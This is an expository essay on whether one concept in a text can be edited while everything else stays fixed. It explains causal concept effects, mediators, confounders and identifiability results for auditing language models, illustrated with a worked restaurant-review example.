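# Entangled concepts in text: can one concept be changed while everything else stays the same?

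## What is a single-concept edit, and what is it for?

A single-concept edit aims to change one property of a text, such as the praise of the food in a restaurant review or the apparent gender of a job applicant, and leave everything else the same. Researchers give a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that takes text as input and returns more text, a label or a score) the versions from before and after the edit, and treat the difference between the two outputs as the effect of that property. The logic comes from laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. This is hard to do with text because its properties tend to occur together. For example, restaurants with good food often have good service, and polite writers are often careful too.

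Take a short, invented review:

> The lobster was excellent and the room was pretty, but our waiter was rude. We ordered a second lobster and stayed until closing.

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and someone wants to know how much the food affects its predictions. Replacing "excellent" with "decent" in the description of the lobster seems safe. The room is still pretty, the waiter is still rude, and diners might well order a second decent lobster. Replacing "excellent" with "inedible" also changes only one word, but then the second sentence, in which the diners order another lobster, no longer makes sense. The editor can leave the contradiction, which gives the model a review that hardly anyone would write, or fix it ("We sent the lobster back and left early"), which also changes how long the diners stayed.

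Real edits have the same problem. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of edited reviews, includes a review that complains about flavourless pasta and a 45-minute wait and ends with "Very poor, indeed". A crowdworker asked to make the food good rewrote the pasta as a fine dish but left the verdict unchanged, with only the wait to justify it.

### Concepts and words

A concept is a property of a text that a person can name, such as praise of the service, politeness or the writer's apparent gender. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes concepts in images, such as "car" or "night time", from individual pixels. In text, the corresponding distinction is between concepts and words. Unlike a concept, a word has a definite position and can be deleted. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives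 the example of a news article about a politician. Even with the name deleted, a classifier could probably still identify the politician, because the choice of politician also affects the adjectives and the other people mentioned.

The praise of the lobster is spread out in the same way. Without "excellent", the second order still implies that the lobster was good. One word can also convey several concepts. Two of the *CEBaB* texts, which are supposed to differ only in what they convey about the ambiance, read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The verb applies to the whole afternoon, including the food and the company.

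The concept a writer intends may differ from the one a reader perceives. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study how a polite or rude tone in an email affects the time until a reply arrives. An analyst who has only the email can observe neither the tone the writer intended nor the tone the reader perceived. Gui and Veitch assume that the two agree. That is often reasonable for the sentiment of a product review. It would be less reasonable for irony, or for a writer's gender, which a reader may guess wrongly from a text whose writer never meant to signal it.

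The *target concept* is the one the editor sets out to change. An *off-target change* is anything else the edit changes, whether or not anyone notices. A *clean edit* changes the target concept and makes no off-target change that could affect the model's output. This standard is looser than "nothing else changed", which no edit could meet, since even replacing one word changes the letters. But it is also harder to check, because it depends on what the model responds to, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. Even replacing "excellent" with "decent" might not be a clean edit, because it removes a strong word as well as a compliment, and a model could be sensitive to strong words of any kind.

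### From the evening to the rating

The simplest causal picture, close to the one Abraham and colleagues draw, is a chain with four links. The first is the state of the world, here the kitchen, the staff and the diners on one particular evening. That state determines the concepts, which are the quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise as the diner experienced them. The concepts shape the text the diner writes, and the model takes that text and returns an output. The concepts may also affect one another, and most of the difficulties come from those effects.

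Only the last link can be repeated, because anyone with access to the model can run it on a new text as often as they like. A causal question, however, always concerns something that did not happen. Here it concerns the *counterfactual text*, which is the text as it would have been had the target concept been different. In the restaurant example, this is what the same diner would have written after the same evening if the lobster had been bad. It is never observed, because the evening cannot be repeated. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), describes this as the general problem of causal inference. For example, a patient either takes a drug or does not, and the other outcome stays unknown.

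With a language model only half of the problem remains. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, distinguish the counterfactual text from the counterfactual prediction, the output the model gives for that text. Once somebody supplies the text, the prediction costs one more run of the model. So the effect of the food on this one prediction is a plain subtraction:

output(counterfactual review) − output(original review)

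If the model predicts four stars for the original and two for the counterfactual, the effect is minus two. All the uncertainty comes from the counterfactual, because an edit is somebody's guess at a text that does not exist. Averaging the effects over many reviews gives a concept effect, which can be defined in more than one way when concepts occur together. In the example from *Text-Transport* (2023), optimism nearly always appears alongside positive emotion, so a researcher has to decide whether to measure the effect of optimism alone or of the two together.

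### Why not just compare reviews?

An edit is an *intervention*, in which someone sets the concept to a new value. An *observation* is easier because no one has to write anything. A researcher collects many real reviews, splits them into those that praise the food and those that complain about it, and compares the model's average output on the two groups. But the groups differ in more than their opinion of the food.

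Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises bicycles in photographs. In their imagined dataset, cars and bicycles often appear in the same picture, so the presence of a car correlates with the answer "bicycle", and a method based only on correlations may indicate that the classifier relies on cars. If editing the cars out of the pictures barely changes the output for "bicycle", the classifier was not using the cars. *CausaLM* gives a similar example for text, in which a commentator's adjectives depend partly on which politician the article is about. Comparing articles with and without positive adjectives therefore also compares articles about different people.

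The politician in that example is a *confounder*, something that influences both the target concept and either the outcome or the rest of the text that drives the outcome. In the restaurant example, the confounder could be an owner who cuts costs by buying poor lobster and hiring untrained waiters, so complaints about the food and the service turn up together. The counterfactual text has to keep the confounder as it was, so it describes a different lobster under the same owner, with a waiter exactly as rude as before.

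A *mediator*, which is something that the target concept causes and through which it affects the outcome, calls for different treatment. The second lobster is a mediator. The diners ordered it because the first was excellent, and the review's mention of it probably raises the predicted rating. If the first lobster had been inedible, they would not have ordered a second. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) use this distinction when they instruct a language model to write the edits. They tell the model to hold the confounding concepts fixed, and they can also tell it that the edit may affect the mediators. They add that someone who wants only the direct effect of the concept should hold the mediators fixed too.

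The lobster example shows why that choice matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model predicts four stars for the original, three when only "excellent" becomes "inedible", and two when the editor also rewrites the second sentence. The total effect of the food, including its consequences, is then minus two stars. The one-star drop from the first edit may not be the direct effect, because the three-star text contradicts itself, and the contradiction may have moved the prediction in either direction. The editor has to rewrite the second sentence to measure the total effect, but doing so spoils the edit for measuring the direct effect.

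An editor can't tell from the text alone which question to have in mind. The survey by Feder and colleagues gives the example of converting a passage from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter is a consequence of where the writer lives or something the edit should leave alone. If annotators decide by intuition, it is hard to say what the resulting pairs of texts test. For some edits, such as the survey's example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, even a fluent writer would struggle to say what the counterfactual is.

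Real texts can stand in for edited ones only if one more condition, *overlap*, holds. Overlap means that texts alike in all other relevant respects occur both with and without the target concept. To learn about the food from unedited reviews, an analyst would want reviews from two diners who both found the room pretty and the waiter rude, ordered a second lobster and stayed until closing, one of whom loved the food while the other hated it. Someone who hates the food will rarely order a second lobster and stay until closing, so overlap fails or nearly fails for reviews like this one.

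The more detail we use to describe texts, the harder it is to find two that match in everything but the concept. Gui and Veitch point out that the full wording of an email determines whether it is polite, so two emails with identical wording can't differ in politeness. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) describe the resulting problem for reviews, which differ in sentiment, product category, specificity, writing quality and style. Films and books, for instance, may sell at different rates and also attract different shares of favourable reviews, so an analyst who wants to know how a favourable review affects sales has to compare films with films and books with books. The description of each review therefore needs enough detail to match similar reviews, but not so much that it reveals the concept under study, as it does once it includes "loved" or "hated". An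 edit can create the matching text when no natural one is available. But if the edited text is unlike anything people write, the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary reviews.

### What the edits are for

The first use of single-concept edits is to explain a model's predictions. In a system that screens CVs, one of the settings in *LIBERTy*, a researcher can change the candidate's experience or race and see how this affects the predicted qualification. The recruiter then gets an explanation based on the candidate's attributes, whereas older methods would list influential words.

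Edits also test robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when incidental features of its input change. Feder and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns to predict diagnoses from several hospitals' records and also picks up each hospital's writing style. Its output should change if an edit changes the diagnosis, but not if the edit changes only the writing style. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies edits while the model is in use, to counter features it has wrongly learned to rely on. The editor must not change anything else, even awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit infeasible.

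Single-concept edits can also be used in audits, to check whether a model relies on a feature it should not use. Gat and colleagues mention a hiring model that should weigh experience and not gender. An auditor can similarly vary a cue suggesting that the model is being tested.

How the difference is interpreted matters most in an audit, because the result can lead people to accuse a model of bias or clear it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, discuss audits for demographic bias and tests of whether the reasoning a model writes out actually led to its answer, but their objection applies to edits in general. An editor has to put the concept "female" into words, either by stating the patient's gender or by swapping the pronouns throughout, and a model may respond differently to these two edits. It may also respond to a rewording that leaves the target concept unchanged.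 Every edit therefore changes the wording along with the concept, and the difference between the model's outputs before and after the edit measures the combined effect of both.

When the output changes after an edit, it can be hard to tell why. In the inedible lobster example, possible causes include the food, the missing second order, the contradiction, the harshness of the new word, and the fact that any word changed at all. An unchanged output is no easier to interpret, because an off-target change can cancel the effect of the target concept.

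## What is the effect of a concept when concepts occur together?

Even someone who knows exactly how a model scores reviews can arrive at several different numbers for the effect of the food. Take a world where each review has only two concepts. F is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it complains about it, and S is 1 or 0 for the service in the same way. Of the reviews that praise the food, 80% also praise the service, but of those that complain about the food only 30% do. In symbols, P(S = 1 | F = 1) = 0.8 and P(S = 1 | F = 0) = 0.3, where P is a proportion of reviews and the vertical bar means "among those with". The model follows a simple rule:

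score = 1 + 2F + S

Praise of the food adds two points and praise of the service adds one.

### Comparing two piles of reviews

With unedited reviews, the comparison is between the averages of two piles:

raw difference = E[f(X) | F = 1] − E[f(X) | F = 0]

X is a review, f(X) is the model's output, and E[…] is the average over a group of reviews. Reviews that praise the food score 1 + 2 + 0.8 = 3.8 on average, and the others score 1 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3. The raw difference is 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the 2 points the model adds for the food. The extra 0.5 comes from the service, which is good more often in the first group (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5).

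The error can be much larger than that. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of horizontal bars from pictures of vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. But if both orientations are equally common and the network is always right, it predicts "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones. The raw difference is therefore 0.8, even though colour has no effect. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations of this kind, gave colour a score of 1.0 on these data and zero when the colours were balanced.

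### Setting the concept

The *causal concept effect* (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues proposed as the remedy, looks almost the same on paper:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(F = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(F = 0)]

The two expressions differ in the "do", which denotes an intervention. E[f(X) | F = 1] is the average of f(X) over reviews that happen to praise the food. E[f(X) | do(F = 1)] is the average over all the reviews as they would have been if someone had made the food good everywhere. To calculate the second average, we need to know what would have happened to the service.

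Suppose first that good food causes good service, perhaps because waiters stay friendlier when nobody sends dishes back. Making all the food good then raises the share of good service to 80%, and making it all bad lowers the share to 30%, so the effect is 3.8 − 1.3 = 2.5. Now suppose instead that a good manager causes both, by hiring a skilled cook and training the waiters. Changing the food then doesn't change the service, so service adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out, leaving an effect of 2.

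Both stories involve the same model and produce the same reviews in the same proportions, with the same scores. A million more reviews would not help an analyst choose between 2 and 2.5, because the choice depends on how restaurants work.

The name CaCE also refers to two different effects. In the equations of Goyal and colleagues, a background process first gives every concept a value. The experimenter then overwrites one value, and the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues call this an important assumption and note that it can fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues use the same formula and name, but in their data a change to one concept also changes the concepts it causes before the text is written. If good food does cause good service, CaCE is 2 in the first version and 2.5 in the second.

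For a single review, the corresponding quantity is the *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE), which Abraham and colleagues define as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(F = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

where x is the review somebody actually wrote, c′ is the new value of the food, and U = u fixes the state of the world on that particular evening. The average remains in the formula because the same evening could have led to several different reviews. Toker and colleagues remove that last bit of chance. They reuse the original text's outline, its invented author and the random numbers behind each concept, and they run the language model that writes the texts so that the same input always gives the same output. That leaves exactly one counterfactual.

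Individual effects can differ a good deal from their average. In the story where food affects service, assume that worse food never improves the service. Out of 100 evenings with good food, 80 had good service, and 30 would still have had it if the food had been bad. Bad food would therefore have made the service worse on 50 evenings, and those reviews would lose three points. The other 50 would lose two. The average is −2.5, although no single review changes by that amount. Abraham and colleagues build their benchmark around the individual effect because they think the most practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input.

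Their data also show that "without the concept" needs a definition. In their toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. It gets two stars if the lobster is terrible instead, and three if the review doesn't mention the lobster. The effect of the food is therefore two stars compared with bad food, but one star compared with no mention of the food.

### The concept with its usual company, or alone

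CaCE depends on how the concepts cause one another, which is often unknown. Two other definitions leave those causal relations aside and specify only what the rest of the text should look like on each side of the comparison. Both concern a reader's response to a text, and here the reader is the model.

The *natural effect*, from *Text-Transport*, lets the rest of the text vary as it usually does:

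natural effect = μ(P₁) − μ(P₀)

P₁ is the distribution of texts that have the concept, along with whatever normally accompanies it, and P₀ is the corresponding distribution of texts without it. μ is the average response to texts drawn from a distribution. In the restaurant example, the natural effect of the food is 2.5, the same as the raw difference. With human readers the two can differ, because people choose what they read, and their politics or mood may influence both the choice and the response. A model does not choose its texts, so the raw difference on a representative sample estimates the natural effect without any editing. This effect is causal in a limited sense. Swapping one set of reviews for the other would change the average score by 2.5, but the food does not cause all of that change.

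The *isolated effect* uses the same rest of the text on both sides. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define it in a form that comes to this for a model:

isolated effect = E[f(1, r) − f(0, r)], with r drawn from P*

Here r is everything in the text except the target concept, f(1, r) is the output for a text that combines r with the concept, and f(0, r) is the output for the same r without it. P* is the *target distribution*, which gives the weight of each r. Under the rule score = 1 + 2F + S, praise of the food adds two points whether the service is good or bad. The isolated effect is therefore 2 for every P*, regardless of whether the cook or the manager is responsible for the good service.

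### The choice of P*

Few models are that simple. Suppose this one gives an extra point when a review praises both the food and the service:

score = 1 + 2F + S + FS

Suppose also that half of the reviews praise the food, and that this praise adds two points to a review that complains about the service and three to one that praises the service. The reviews that praise the food now score 1 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 4.6 on average, the others still score 1.3, and the raw difference rises to 3.3. The isolated effect of praising the food is an average of two and three points, so it depends on how many reviews complain about the service and how many praise it.

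Lin and colleagues single out two choices of P*. The *isolated average treatment effect* (IATE) draws the rest of the text from all the reviews. Good service appears in 55% of them (half of 80% plus half of 30%), so the IATE is 2 + 0.55 = 2.55. The *isolated average treatment effect on the treated* (IATT) draws the rest only from texts that have the concept (the "treated" texts, a term from medical trials). Among reviews that praise the food, 80% praise the service, so the IATT is 2.8. P* can also come from a different collection of texts. If a company plans to use the model on reviews of a chain where 90% of customers praise the service, the relevant effect is 2.9.

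Anyone who edits texts also makes this choice, often without noticing. Editors who turn praise of the food into complaints start from reviews that mostly describe good service, and they will see an average drop of 2.8. If they instead turn complaints about the food into praise, they start from reviews of which 30% praise the service, and they will see an average rise of 2.3. Two teams could therefore test the same model and get effects that differ by half a point, even if their edits changed only what the reviews say about the food.

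The IATT requires less overlap than the IATE. Suppose some reviews mention that the diners walked out before dessert, and nobody who liked the food ever writes that. Computing the IATE requires the model's score for a review that praises the food and reports walking out. The IATT doesn't require such a text, because it starts from reviews that already praise the food. Each of those reviews must still have a plausible counterpart that complains about the food, so a review that mentions a second order of lobster would remain a problem.

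Gui and Veitch also average over texts that have the concept, but they hold even more of the text fixed. They divide it into a part that depends only on the target concept, a part that depends only on other properties, and a part that depends on both. They count only what passes through the first part as the effect. If the target concept is food in a restaurant review, "the lobster was excellent" might belong to the first part, and "the waiter was right to recommend the lobster" to the third, since it depends on both food and service. They call their definition reasonable but not the only possible one.

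Some concepts come in degrees. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, discuss how the formality of a university course description affects enrolment. They score each description by the share of readers who would call it formal. Then they compare two reweighted versions of the real collection, one giving more weight to formal descriptions and the other to informal ones, while keeping the distribution of content, length, politeness and other properties the same in both. The two versions match as collections, but individual descriptions are not paired with informal versions of themselves.

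That is a weaker requirement than a clean edit. If an editor makes the food bad in every review that praises it and accidentally shuffles the remarks about service among those reviews, many individual effects will be wrong. But 80% of the edited reviews will still praise the service, so the average drop will still be the correct 2.8. If the editor instead makes the service a little worse in every review, the average will be wrong too.

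Wibisono and Wang also describe what happens when the record of the other properties is incomplete. If it leaves out length, and formal descriptions tend to be longer, the comparison measures formality and length together, which they call a "bundled policy". The natural effect is the extreme case, where nothing else is held fixed and the bundle includes everything that usually comes with the concept. Many attempts to measure an isolated effect probably measure something between that and the natural effect.

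### Gender, education and a hiring score

Suppose a model scores CVs, and gender influences education because schools or families treat girls and boys differently. Should an edit that changes the candidate's gender also change the degree? (The example sets aside the dispute over whether gender can be a cause at all.)

One can measure either the direct effect, with the degree held fixed, or the total effect, and the two can have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so a pill with a harmful direct effect could still reduce the number of cases.

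For hiring, Pearl cites a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". By that standard, an auditor should change the gender on the CV and leave the degree alone. Changing both gives something closer to the CV this person would have had if she had grown up as a man, and it measures the total effect of gender, including any effect through schooling.

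In the CV data that Toker and colleagues generated, gender affects education, which affects work experience and certificates, and the true quality label depends on those. Gender has no direct effect on the label, but its total effect is 0.369, measured by adding up the changes in the probabilities of the three possible labels. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 0.208. Toker and colleagues suggest that its training made it less sensitive to demographic concepts, which may be right. But education can change along with gender in these pairs of CVs, so 0.208 doesn't show how much GPT-4o responds to gender itself. A model that used only education would also get a figure above zero.

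Producing the total effect by editing is also hard, because the editor has to guess how the education would have changed. Toker and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to edit CVs under different instructions, and compared the results with their own counterfactuals, in which education responds to gender. In theory, the best instruction is to hold the confounders constant and let the mediators vary. They say this instruction performed best, but in the averages they print, the instruction to hold everything else constant has a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57). The difference comes from only one dataset and three models being explained.

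There is also more than one direct effect. A *controlled direct effect* holds the mediator at a value the analyst picks. In the restaurant example with the extra point, and with food affecting service, this effect is 2 if the service is always bad and 3 if it is always good. Pearl's *natural direct effect* leaves the mediator at the value it had before the change. If the food goes from bad to good but the waiters behave as they did when it was bad, 30% of reviews praise the service and the effect is 2.3. Despite the shared name, this is nearly the opposite of the natural effect in *Text-Transport*, which lets everything that accompanies the concept change with it.

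The reverse experiment keeps the food bad and gives diners the service they would have had with good food. The resulting change, the *natural indirect effect*, is 0.5. The direct effect of 2.3 and the indirect effect of 0.5 add up to 2.8, but the total effect is 3.3. The remaining 0.5 is the bonus for reviews that praise both, which appears only when the food and the service improve together. Subtracting the direct effect from the total therefore does not necessarily give the indirect effect.

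An auditor may accept some mediators and not others. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) works through a hiring example in which gender affects both education and hobbies. If all the candidates were men, 9 of 12 would be hired. If they were women with the education and hobbies they would have had as men, 8 of 12 would be, so the natural direct effect is −1/12, a sign of direct discrimination. The survey treats the path through education as explainable and the path through hobbies as unfair. To match that view, an edit would have to change the gender and any hobbies that depend on it but keep the degree, a distinction the editor could not get from the CV itself.

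### Which quantity to report

For the model with the extra point, the quantities answer these questions:

| Question | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model score the two kinds of review as people write them? | Natural effect | 3.3 |
| What is praise of the food worth to the model, averaged over all reviews? | IATE | 2.55 |
| How much do reviews that praise the food gain from that praise? | IATT | 2.8 |
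| What would change if every kitchen went from bad to good? | Total effect | 3.3 if food affects service, 2.55 if a manager causes both |
| What would change if the kitchens improved and the waiters behaved as they did with bad food? | Natural direct effect | 2.3 if food affects service |
| What would this one review have scored after a different meal? | ICaCE | Depends on the review |

*Text-Transport* argues for the natural effect. It is hard to say what the effect of optimism would mean without the positive emotion that usually comes with it, and few texts could show that effect. The natural effect is measured on texts that people write. It is also the right quantity for predicting how a model's average output will differ between two kinds of text it will receive in use.

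The weakness of the natural effect is that it depends on the collection of texts as well as on the model. In a city where 80% of reviews praise the service, whether or not they praise the food, the natural effect under the original rule would be 2 instead of 2.5, even though the model is the same. *Text-Transport* found significant shifts of this kind in readers' responses to hateful comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab.

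Lin and colleagues argue for the isolated effect using the example of machine-written texts that contain factual errors and may also contain inflammatory language. If an analyst measures the effect of the errors without separating it from the effect of the language, the publisher can't tell whether to correct the facts, soften the tone or do both. Statistical methods can estimate the isolated effect from unedited texts, but only under further assumptions. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) reports that naive estimates are significantly biased because a text mixes the feature under study with other features that affect the outcome. Whether the raw difference counts as biased depends on the target, though, because it is a fine estimate of the natural effect for a model.

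The isolated effect is the better measure when auditing a model for use of a forbidden feature. Suppose the model is meant to ignore the food and does, with the rule score = 1 + S. The natural effect of the food is still 0.5, because good food comes with good service, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model uses the food. Now suppose the rule is score = 1 + S − 0.5F, so that the model takes off half a point for praise of the food. The natural effect is then exactly zero, and the same auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the food.

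## Is a clean edit impossible in principle?

People who say that no edit can change only one concept may be making any of four objections. Some concepts are totals of others, so they cannot change unless those others do. Most concepts can be expressed in many ways, so no single text is the counterfactual. Some edited texts are absurd. And it may be impossible to tell from texts alone which of their properties are separate.

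### Totals and their parts

Take the review with the excellent lobster, the pretty room and the rude waiter. Suppose its overall sentiment is a weighted sum of three opinions, each worth +1 or −1:

overall = 0.5 × food + 0.3 × service + 0.2 × ambiance = 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4

This total is calculated from the opinions and their weights, so no edit can make it negative without changing at least one of them. The editor could make the lobster bad, which brings the total to −0.6. Or the editor could make the diner care more about manners than about food, and with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is −0.2. Both edits make the review negative, but a model that responds mainly to remarks about food would treat them very differently.

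Medical researchers ran into the same problem with cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes how experimenters changed patients' total cholesterol through diet. Higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others, because a diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL.

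Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that a standard causal model can't express the constraint that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, because it lets an experimenter set all three at once to values that don't add up. Their extended models rule out those settings but need a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) presents a case in which no causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease as variables gives valid predictions for the interventions considered.

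One solution is to edit the parts and let the total change with them. *iTAG* (2026), a method for generating texts with known causal relations, avoids the problem by excluding pairs of concepts that overlap, such as "court ruling" and "legal decision", and concepts for which nobody can imagine a higher or lower value against a comparable background. Another solution is to stop requiring the parts to stay fixed. Philosophers say a total "supervenes" on its parts, and Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the usual objections to interventions on such properties rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should control for. On that view, spoiling the lobster is one of the legitimate ways to change the overall sentiment.

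The objection also depends on how one defines the concept. The flavourless-pasta review in *CEBaB* ended with the verdict "Very poor, indeed", and an editor can change those words without changing what the review says about the pasta or the wait. Overall sentiment can't change alone if it means the sum of the opinions, but it can if it means the stated verdict.

### One concept, many wordings

In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to the water. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán used the episode to ask whether water kills, and Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, follows the question as it becomes more precise. It starts as whether fresh water kills, then narrows to whether a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September kills, compared with drinking only from other pumps. The last version adds that the drinker starts rehydration treatment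 when diarrhoea begins. Hernán advises refining the question "until no meaningful vagueness remains", though Lundberg adds that some vagueness is unavoidable in social science.

"Does bad food lower the rating?" is just as vague, because the lobster could be inedible, bland or overcooked. Similarly, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that in experiments with written profiles of political candidates, many different passages would count as mentioning a candidate's military service. Researchers cannot directly randomise the feature they care about, only which text a respondent reads.

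The vagueness is harmless if all the versions have the same effect, a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*. For edits it requires

f(x′) = f(x″)

for any two texts x′ and x″ that make the food bad and keep everything else that matters. Neubrander and colleagues assume something similar when they rule out "hidden versions of treatment".

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model predicts 4.0 stars for the original review. It predicts 3.0 if the lobster is described as "inedible", 3.4 if "bland" and 3.2 if "overcooked". The effect of bad food is then −1.0, −0.6 or −0.8, depending on the word. If unhappy diners use the three words 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, the average effect is −0.74, but a different mix of words could give a different average.

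Rewording a text can affect a real model's answers about as much as changing the concept does. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. They describe three possible remedies: specify the edit so narrowly that the remaining versions don't differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. Wording does not always obscure the concept's effect. When they compared gender edits with paraphrases in a task that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, they still found a clear gender bias.

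In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that an effect can be well defined even when there are several ways to change its cause. Hernán and a colleague had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined, because dieting and exercise might lead to different death rates at the same weight. Pearl replies that this confuses a state with the means of producing it. Air pressure in a tyre affects how bumpy the ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. In his framework, do(X = x) means an ideal intervention that sets X and acts on nothing else.

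This reply works better for the diner than for the model. The quality of the lobster is a state of the world, and the diner would react to a worse lobster in some way, even if we can't find out how. The model receives only words, and a text contains no praise apart from the words that convey it. In Pearl's own account, an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" combines several actions, so its effect is a range of values unless we make further assumptions. "Make the review complain about the food" is the same kind of instruction. Its effect in the example is between −0.6 and −1.0, and the single value of −0.74 depends on the assumed shares of the three words.

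### Texts that nobody would write

Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, note that people express the same positive sentiment with "tasty" for food and "thrilling" for films. An editor who turned a film review into a restaurant review but kept the sentiment words would call the food "thrilling". Yan and colleagues therefore restrict the choice of words by subject, so that an edit to the sentiment of a restaurant review uses words that suit food.

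Absurd texts are still possible texts, and a model will score them, but the score may reveal little about ordinary reviews.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied how single words affect models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Swapping words in ordinary sentences would have turned most of the sentences into nonsense, so they gave the models inputs that contained only one word. Words that correlated strongly with a label in the training data raised the models' probability for that label more than weakly correlated words did. The difference was 2.2 percentage points in one dataset and between 7.9 and 14.7 points in another. Gardner and colleagues warn that the models may treat the same words differently in context.

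How often an edit leads to nonsense depends on the concept and the text. A diner who loved the meal will rarely write a furious review, but might if the waiter insulted the guests, so an editor can write such a review that makes sense.

### What texts alone cannot settle

The fourth objection has a theorem behind it. Suppose a computer receives millions of reviews, with no labels, and has to discover the separate factors behind them. Let the true factors be the quality of the food, F, and of the service, S, and let them vary independently, each following the same bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two others:

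A = (F + S)/√2  and  B = (F − S)/√2

A measures how good the evening was, and B measures how much better the food was than the service. Like F and S, A and B are independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows A and B can recover F and S, so a process that writes reviews from A and B can produce exactly the same reviews, equally often. The computer therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one. If it uses A and B, an edit that raises A by one unit will improve the food and the service by about 0.7 each.

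Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this happens in general. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d with a density

p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each component of f(z) changes with every component of z. A method given only the resulting data cannot distinguish z from f(z), so if it separates the factors correctly for one, it mixes them for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

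The theorem applies only to learning without labels, when the data could have come from any process. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but they had little success exploiting it in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not identify the good models without labels. The theorem therefore limits automatic discovery of concepts, but it doesn't prevent a person who already knows what food and service are from replacing "excellent" with "bland" in a restaurant review.

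In work aimed at text, Yan and colleagues proved that the content and style behind a text can both be recovered without labels or paired examples, even when style depends on content, under three main conditions. Content here means things like which dish the diners ordered, and style includes sentiment about the dish. The process that turns content and style into text must be smooth and reversible, style must influence less of the text than content does, and neither may influence everything that the other does. A further technical condition is that the influences vary enough. Tense fits well because it shows mainly in the verbs. Sentiment about the lobster fits less well when it also explains why the diners ordered a second one and stayed until closing. The theorem also only separates content as a whole from style as a whole, so if opinions of the food and the service both count as style,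 it doesn't guarantee that they can be separated from each other.

Some newer theorems concern text or language models directly. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the distribution of texts determines a hierarchy of discrete concepts up to a relabelling of their values, so one could discover a two-valued concept without knowing which value means "good". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) shows that texts which differ in only one concept are linearly separable in the internal representations of models that learn by predicting the next word, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the two groups. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) describes such a representation as a weighted mixture of terms, one for each concept, provided that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. Irony would make that condition harder to meet. None of these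 theorems guarantees that a given text has a counterpart that differs in only one concept, and the separability result assumes that such pairs exist.

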